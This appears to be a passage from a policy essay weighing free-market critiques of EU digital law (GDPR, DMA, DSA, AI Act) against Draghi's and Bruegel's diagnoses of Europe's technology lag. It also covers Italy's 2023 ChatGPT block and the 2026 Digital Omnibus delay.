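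The charge overstates how closed Europe is. Companies can also send data abroad under standard contract terms that the Commission has approved, and a third arrangement with the United States has been in force since July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. But the contract terms are not always enough, and in May 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers to the United States that relied on them.

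In the EPICENTER report, Patryk Wachowiec, also of FOR, focuses on costs within Europe. Small firms and charities have to pay for records, training and sometimes a data protection officer, and may comply on paper without protecting anyone better. National authorities also disagree about what the law means. Poland's highest administrative court, for example, decided that car number plates are not personal data, while courts in other member states have decided that they are. Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data, so Wachowiec is less convincing when he says that AI developers need fresh consent each time they reuse it.

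### Stronger enforcers

Stagnaro and Năsulea open the report with proposals to lighten the GDPR. Small firms that handle low-risk data would get exemptions and standard templates, and companies would get clear rules for sharing anonymised data. But the report also proposes strengthening the European Data Protection Board, through which national authorities coordinate, by giving it central oversight of cross-border cases and binding powers. This would extend the Board's existing power to settle some disputes between authorities.

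The proposals on platforms go further. The report suggests an independent EU unit to enforce the DMA and the DSA, because the Commission is a political body as well as a regulator. It calls the DMA's merger duties "extremely weak" because gatekeepers only have to notify the Commission. It also suggests "some form of unbundling" if the DMA achieves little. This would mean separating a platform's related services, as the EU has done in the energy sector.

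The report does not simply call for deregulation. Central enforcement fits easily with free-market views, because complying with one interpretation of a law costs a business less than complying with 27. Unbundling is much harder to reconcile with them. Splitting a company once may be less intrusive than supervising it forever, but the report doesn't say how anyone would decide that the DMA had failed. It also includes a version of Colangelo's chapter, which argues that nobody has properly shown a market failure. If he is right, there is no good reason to split these companies up.

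### The regulator's reply and the ChatGPT block

Guido Scorza defends the GDPR in the book by Sileoni and Stagnaro, and admits that his view has few supporters outside the data protection authorities. He points out that the regulation's full title also mentions the free movement of data. The regulation seldom forbids the use of data and mostly sets conditions for it, which become stricter as the risk increases. Foreign companies must follow the same rules in Europe as European ones. People can also take their data when they change provider, which helps new companies compete.

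The argument about equal rules is only partly right. A European start-up usually has to comply from its first day, while an American one can grow at home before it enters Europe. Scorza himself concedes that small firms find the rules harder to follow than multinationals do. He also admits that regulators often have to choose between acting quickly in one country and acting uniformly but slowly across Europe.

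His own authority made that choice with ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses and some payment card details. The authority then examined the whole service, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there.

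The order had four grounds. OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was collecting their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on them. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI said the service was for people over 13.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI explained its use of data, let people object to it, asked users their age, and based its training on either consent or legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, reported on 28 April that it had made the main changes, and restored the service that day. The two sides still disagreed about a public information campaign. OpenAI offered a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and some newspaper notices, but the Garante objected that it had not agreed to the content.

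In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Scorza took part in the meeting. IBL published his chapter that same month, but it doesn't discuss the case. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine while it considered the appeal. IBL does not appear to have published a statement on the block.

The block quickly led OpenAI to make changes, including giving users across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data. But people in Italy lost the service for four weeks, while the rest of the EU kept it. An order with a deadline might have brought the same changes without the interruption, though perhaps not as fast.

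In IBL's book, Giulia Pastorella, a member of the Italian parliament, uses ChatGPT's false statements about people as an example of an old law, the GDPR, being applied to something its drafters never imagined. She thinks these statements have little to do with privacy in the strict sense. But the GDPR has always required accurate data, and a false accusation can ruin someone's reputation whether a person or a program wrote it. Her point is stronger about the remedy. A company can correct a wrong entry in a customer file, but a language model has no entry to edit. The Garante accepted that correction might be technically impossible and asked for deletion in that case. When ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI was still working on how to correct the chatbot's mistakes about people.

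## Does regulation explain Europe's lag in technology?

These complaints rest on the belief that Europe would have a stronger technology industry if it regulated less. IBL and EPICENTER both cite Mario Draghi in support. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote the European Commission's *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), known as the Draghi report. He criticises EU digital law, but he also names many other causes of Europe's lag and proposes far more public spending than free-market writers usually accept.

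### Draghi's diagnosis

Draghi counts about 100 technology-focused EU laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Like IBL's authors, he objects that many of these laws dictate how companies must behave before anything has gone wrong, such as the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models. Limits on storing and processing data also make it expensive to build the large data sets needed to train AI. He concludes that only big companies, many of them not European, can afford to comply. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying of the EU's privacy and AI laws that "we are killing our companies".

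The rest of his diagnosis has little to do with digital law. A growing business faces different company, tax and labour rules in each member state. Between 2008 and 2021 Europeans founded 147 start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad. The EU raises 5 per cent of the world's venture capital and the United States 52 per cent. European companies pay two to three times the American price for electricity. Relative to GDP, EU governments spend about as much on research as the American government, but only a tenth of that money goes through the EU. The EU's main fund for radically new technologies had €256 million in 2024, while DARPA, the American defence research agency, had $4.1 billion.

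Draghi therefore wants the EU to reform its research programme and then double its budget to €200 billion over seven years, with a European agency modelled on DARPA. Public computing centres would offer start-ups computing time in exchange for shares or royalties. His wider plan calls for closing an investment gap that the Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, puts at around €800 billion a year. In a speech a year later, published in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said that the need had grown to nearly €1,200 billion and that the public share of it had risen from 24 to 43 per cent, largely because of defence.

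### What IBL takes from Draghi

Istituto Bruno Leoni's *Un programma di mercato per la Commissione europea* (2025) presents EPICENTER's proposals to Italian readers. It quotes Draghi on slow growth and on the need for the EU to "do less", and endorses his view that weak pension savings hold back innovation. Its position on public money is the opposite of Draghi's. It calls for lower public debt and for state aid only where markets fail, and it opposes policies that steer private investment towards favoured technologies. However, it supports continued government funding for basic research.

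No IBL author appears to have published a response to the €800 billion plan itself. The programme's demands would leave little room for the plan's public funding, though Draghi originally expected private investors to supply about three-quarters of the money.

EPICENTER's contributors don't all agree about industrial policy. In *Draghi's Dilemma* (2025), Reimers accepts a European DARPA and would relax competition rules so that large "European Champions" can emerge in strategic sectors. Reimers, who works for Timbro, also recalls that in 1994 the Commission forecast ten times as many television channels by the end of the century and three times as many cable subscribers, but missed the importance of the internet. That mistake is a good reason to distrust officials who pick technologies, and it also counts against European Champions. It counts less against a DARPA, which can back many risky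 projects and expect most of them to fail.

In *Is Draghi Right*, Kirkegaard, Gros and colleagues (2025) take a position between Draghi's and IBL's. They would cut the regulatory burden first and use common European debt only for what other reforms leave unfunded, most likely defence.

### Savings or rules?

In the first chapter of Stagnaro and Năsulea's *Digital Revival?*, Cécile Philippe, president of the French think tank Institut économique Molinari, starts with investment rather than regulation. In 2022 businesses spent 1.39 per cent of GDP on research and development in the EU and 2.83 per cent in the United States. Philippe attributes much of the difference to a lack of long-term savings.

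Her explanation begins in the first half of the twentieth century, when war and inflation destroyed many European pension funds. Most governments chose not to rebuild them and relied instead on pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners and no fund builds up to invest. Bank loans were enough for firms that grew slowly, but they suit new technology ventures badly, because most of these fail and a lender doesn't share in the profits of the few that succeed. Pension funds can buy shares and wait decades for a return, and they keep about 58 per cent of their assets in their own country.

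At the end of 2021, pension funds held assets worth 34 per cent of GDP in the EU, compared with an OECD average of 100 per cent. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain the figure was between 8 and 15 per cent. Europe's stock markets are also small. European companies' shares were worth 70 per cent of GDP at the end of 2020, against an OECD average of 147 per cent. Philippe takes these figures from a 2023 study by Nicolas Marques and Aurélien Portuese, who put the shortfall at €10.4 trillion.

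These figures show a large difference but don't establish its cause. Software companies spend more on research than carmakers do, so Europe's low research spending partly results from having few software companies. Draghi also thinks Europe's shortage of venture capital partly reflects low demand, because a firm that can't easily expand across the continent needs less money. Europe doesn't lack savings. By Draghi's figures, EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022 and American households €840 billion, but Europeans keep much more of their savings in bank deposits.

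Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have pension savings worth more than their yearly GDP but the same EU digital laws as Italy, so they are a useful test of Philippe's theory. Sweden produced Spotify, and the Netherlands produced ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. That fits the theory, although none of the three has produced a company the size of Google, and Philippe doesn't make this comparison.

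Her chapter blames some regulation for the gap, but mainly the financial rules that limit what banks and insurers may invest in. This counts against the view that EU digital law explains most of the gap. Another EPICENTER paper, *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2025), instead lists overregulation, fragmented markets and fear of risk as the main causes. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, names low investment as the chief cause and digital regulation as another important one.

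Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, gives the most direct reply in *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026). It points out that in 2003 Europe already accounted for only 22 per cent of the world's high-tech research spending and the United States for 55 per cent. Ten years later the shares were 18 and 53 per cent. European industry had specialised in cars and similar products long before the GDPR applied.

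The GDPR and the AI Act came too late to have created the gap, but they could have widened it. Older rules could also have contributed. For example, IBL's programme criticises employment protection, which makes it more expensive to abandon a risky project because the company can't easily dismiss the staff.

Bruegel's other example is China, whose best models it put at about two months behind the American ones. Chinese companies face strict censorship, limits on sending data abroad and frequent new decrees. But China also shuts out many American platforms, so its own companies grew without facing their strongest competitors. The example shows that heavy regulation doesn't always prevent a strong AI industry, though the regulation may still do harm. Investment may matter more than regulation. From 2013 to 2024, private investors put $471 billion into AI in the United States, $119 billion in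 China and around $50 billion in the EU.

Survey evidence that regulation holds back investment in Europe is weaker than it seems. IBL's programme repeats Draghi's figure that more than 60 per cent of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, but Zach Meyers, in the Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act*, notes that American firms are even more likely to name business regulation as a barrier. He thinks complex rules are "probably not the main reason" for Europe's weak technology investment, but that they certainly contribute to it.

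### What the rules cost

Economists have measured some effects of the GDPR by comparing Europe with the United States before and after May 2018, when the law began to apply. *Rules That Empower* (Decarolis, De Gregorio and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Mert Demirer and three co-authors, who used records from a large cloud-computing provider. EU firms cut data storage by 26 per cent and data processing by 15 per cent relative to similar American firms. Demirer's team estimates that a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data would have had the same effect. Part of the fall was intended, since the GDPR requires companies to keep only the data they need.

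Sánchez de la Cruz also cites research by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who found that venture deals in Europe fell by 26 per cent relative to the United States, with the biggest effect on young companies that depend on data. The comparison is reasonable, although any other change that affected only Europe or only the United States at the time would distort it.

Even if the GDPR caused the whole 26 per cent fall in the number of deals, it would explain little of the gap. If the money invested fell by the same percentage, reversing the fall would raise the EU's share of the world's venture capital from 5 per cent to a little under 7, compared with 52 per cent for the United States.

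Two other results that Sánchez de la Cruz cites need more caution. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of apps left Google's app store after the GDPR and that the number of new apps fell by half. But they had no unaffected apps for comparison, so the law's effect is harder to separate from the effects of other changes in the store. Sánchez de la Cruz also writes that web traffic and data use fell by 10 to 15 per cent because of consent barriers. But the research he cites, by Guy Aridor and colleagues, is about tracking. A company that served travel websites could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers because people had used their new right to refuse tracking, not because they had stopped using the web.

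Nobody can measure what the AI Act's high-risk duties cost until companies have to follow them, and forecasts vary widely. In 2021 the Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complies. EPICENTER cites an estimate of up to €400,000, which is much higher mainly because it includes setting up a quality management system. A medical device manufacturer already has such a system, but a ten-person software company probably doesn't.

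Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with businesses and civil society groups for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. Companies preparing for the Act generally supported its aims but complained of duplicate paperwork and unclear responsibilities. Another concern in the interviews was that firms would avoid high-risk products, take longer to develop others, and find investors more sceptical. The Act could slow innovation in these ways, but 15 interviews can't show by how much.

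### Do EU rules travel?

Defenders of EU regulation also argue that Europe can set rules for the rest of the world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and it will often apply them everywhere if running two versions of a product costs more than running one.

Stagnaro and Năsulea's report says that this plan failed. Its introduction argues that large platforms responded by keeping new services out of Europe, and that this hurt European businesses and households. The Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, similarly blames the GDPR for the late arrival of AI tools from Google and Microsoft in *Brussels is About to Protect Citizens from Intelligence* (2024).

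Google, Meta and Apple have all delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's data protection authority asked for more information about privacy. Meta launched the social network Threads in July 2023 and brought it to the EU in December. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the DMA, and they reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

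But EU rules have also spread. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its consumers worldwide, and Decarolis and colleagues report that Meta also applied parts of the law globally. Brazil passed a similar data protection law that year. Apple put the EU's standard charging port on all its new iPhones in September 2023. Since December 2025 Japan has required Apple and Google to allow rival app stores, much as the DMA does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but Meta refused.

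Bradford's theory explains much of this mixture. It's expensive to make a different phone socket or a separate privacy system for each continent, but easy to switch off a feature in one region. In March 2024, for instance, Apple opened iPhones to other app stores only in the EU. The DMA and the AI Act will therefore often lead to European versions of products, or to delays, unless other governments pass similar laws.

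The delays hurt people and businesses who would have used the services. But they are poor evidence about why Europe lacks technology companies of its own, because a missing American product leaves room for a European one. The delays would matter more for growth if firms across the economy fell behind in adopting AI. Draghi worries about this, but he attributes it mainly to firm size, since only 7 per cent of small and medium-sized firms in the EU used AI in 2023, compared with 30 per cent of large ones.

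### Repeal, amendment or better enforcement

The Martens Centre's post, the most radical of these critics' texts, argued before the AI Act passed that Europe didn't need a law on AI at all. It argued that governments should regulate healthcare, education or policing without regard to the technology, so that a rule on fake photographs would apply equally to AI and Photoshop. It also wanted courts to settle new disputes by precedent, and in this respect it is the closest of these texts to Bruno Leoni's own thinking.

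Silicon Continent, a blog about the European economy, also treats the Act as a law to scrap. It quotes Mazzini, the Act's main drafter, as wanting to stop it or change it substantially. He now doubts whether AI technology needs its own regulation and thinks closing specific legal gaps would have been better. The blog also cites an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to each pupil and planned to stay out of Europe because they believed it would soon be illegal there. That exaggerates the law. Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law, explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that the Act permits teaching software to adapt to pupils' results, subject to the high-risk duties. The Act does ban software that infers pupils' emotions.

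Silicon Continent has a better argument about why the EU regulates so much. The EU's budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' national income, so officials who want to achieve something pass laws, and the people who negotiated those laws are reluctant to admit mistakes. Rangone reports a similar view among experts, that regulation has become a substitute for investment. If this is right, the larger budget Draghi proposes might reduce the pressure for new laws. IBL wants fewer laws and less public spending, so it would have to find another way to restrain Brussels.

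Its programme proposes a moratorium on new regulation, a review of existing rules, and better measurement of what they cost. It says the DMA and the AI Act should be "called into question" and the DSA revised, but does not demand repeal. Sánchez de la Cruz adds expiry dates for major laws and a requirement to remove two rules for each new one. His model is British Columbia, which cut 37 per cent of its 383,000 regulatory requirements within three years from 2001 and then grew faster than the rest of Canada. The province also sells a lot of timber, gas and coal, and commodity prices rose steeply in that decade, so deregulation can't explain all of that growth.

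Meyers would keep the Act and apply it better. He likes that many of its duties specify results and that companies help write the technical standards. He worries more about enforcement, because dozens of national authorities could interpret the law differently, as they have with the GDPR. He suggests that each country put a single body in charge or find a quick way to settle conflicts.

People who defend the Act's purpose want many of the same changes. Hacker and colleagues would remove duplicate duties and leave more detail to industry-specific rules, without weakening protection. Decarolis and colleagues (including Mariateresa Maggiolino, who also contributed to IBL's book) reject both new rules and "dramatic deregulation", and ask for smart enforcement. EPICENTER asks for clearer definitions and help for small firms, so it is closer to these defenders than to the Martens Centre on how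 to improve the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU chose mainly to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. Draghi had called in September 2025 for suspending them until their drawbacks were clearer, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules would have begun to apply. It moved the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

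The amendment also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI systems that produce sexual images of children. In March Bruegel had named nudification as an example of a harm that the original Act missed, because the Act assigns most duties according to a system's intended purpose.

IBL and EPICENTER got only part of what they had asked for. The delay gives companies time, but it isn't the challenge to the Act's purpose that IBL wanted in its programme, and the new ban conflicts with a moratorium on regulation. Sánchez de la Cruz had also asked the Commission to pause its plans for a telecommunications law, the Digital Networks Act, but the Commission proposed it in January 2026.

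The ban fits free-market ideas better than it first appears. Lawmakers acted after the harm had occurred, and they prohibited a result instead of prescribing how companies must work. This is close to Mazzini's advice to fill specific gaps and to the IBL authors' preference for acting on proven harm. It also illustrates their point about the limits of lawmakers' knowledge, since the drafters of a detailed law did not foresee one of the technology's nastier uses.

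There is no evidence that IBL or EPICENTER influenced the amendment. Much more powerful people wanted a delay, including Draghi. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were also late, as Meyers had predicted when he called their original deadline of April 2025 unrealistic.

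Rangone objects that postponement, by changing central provisions just before they apply, makes the law less predictable and weakens trust in it. IBL ought to recognise this problem, because its book's preface contains a very similar complaint about unstable rules. Postponement also gave companies that waited an advantage over those that prepared early and spent money sooner than they needed to.
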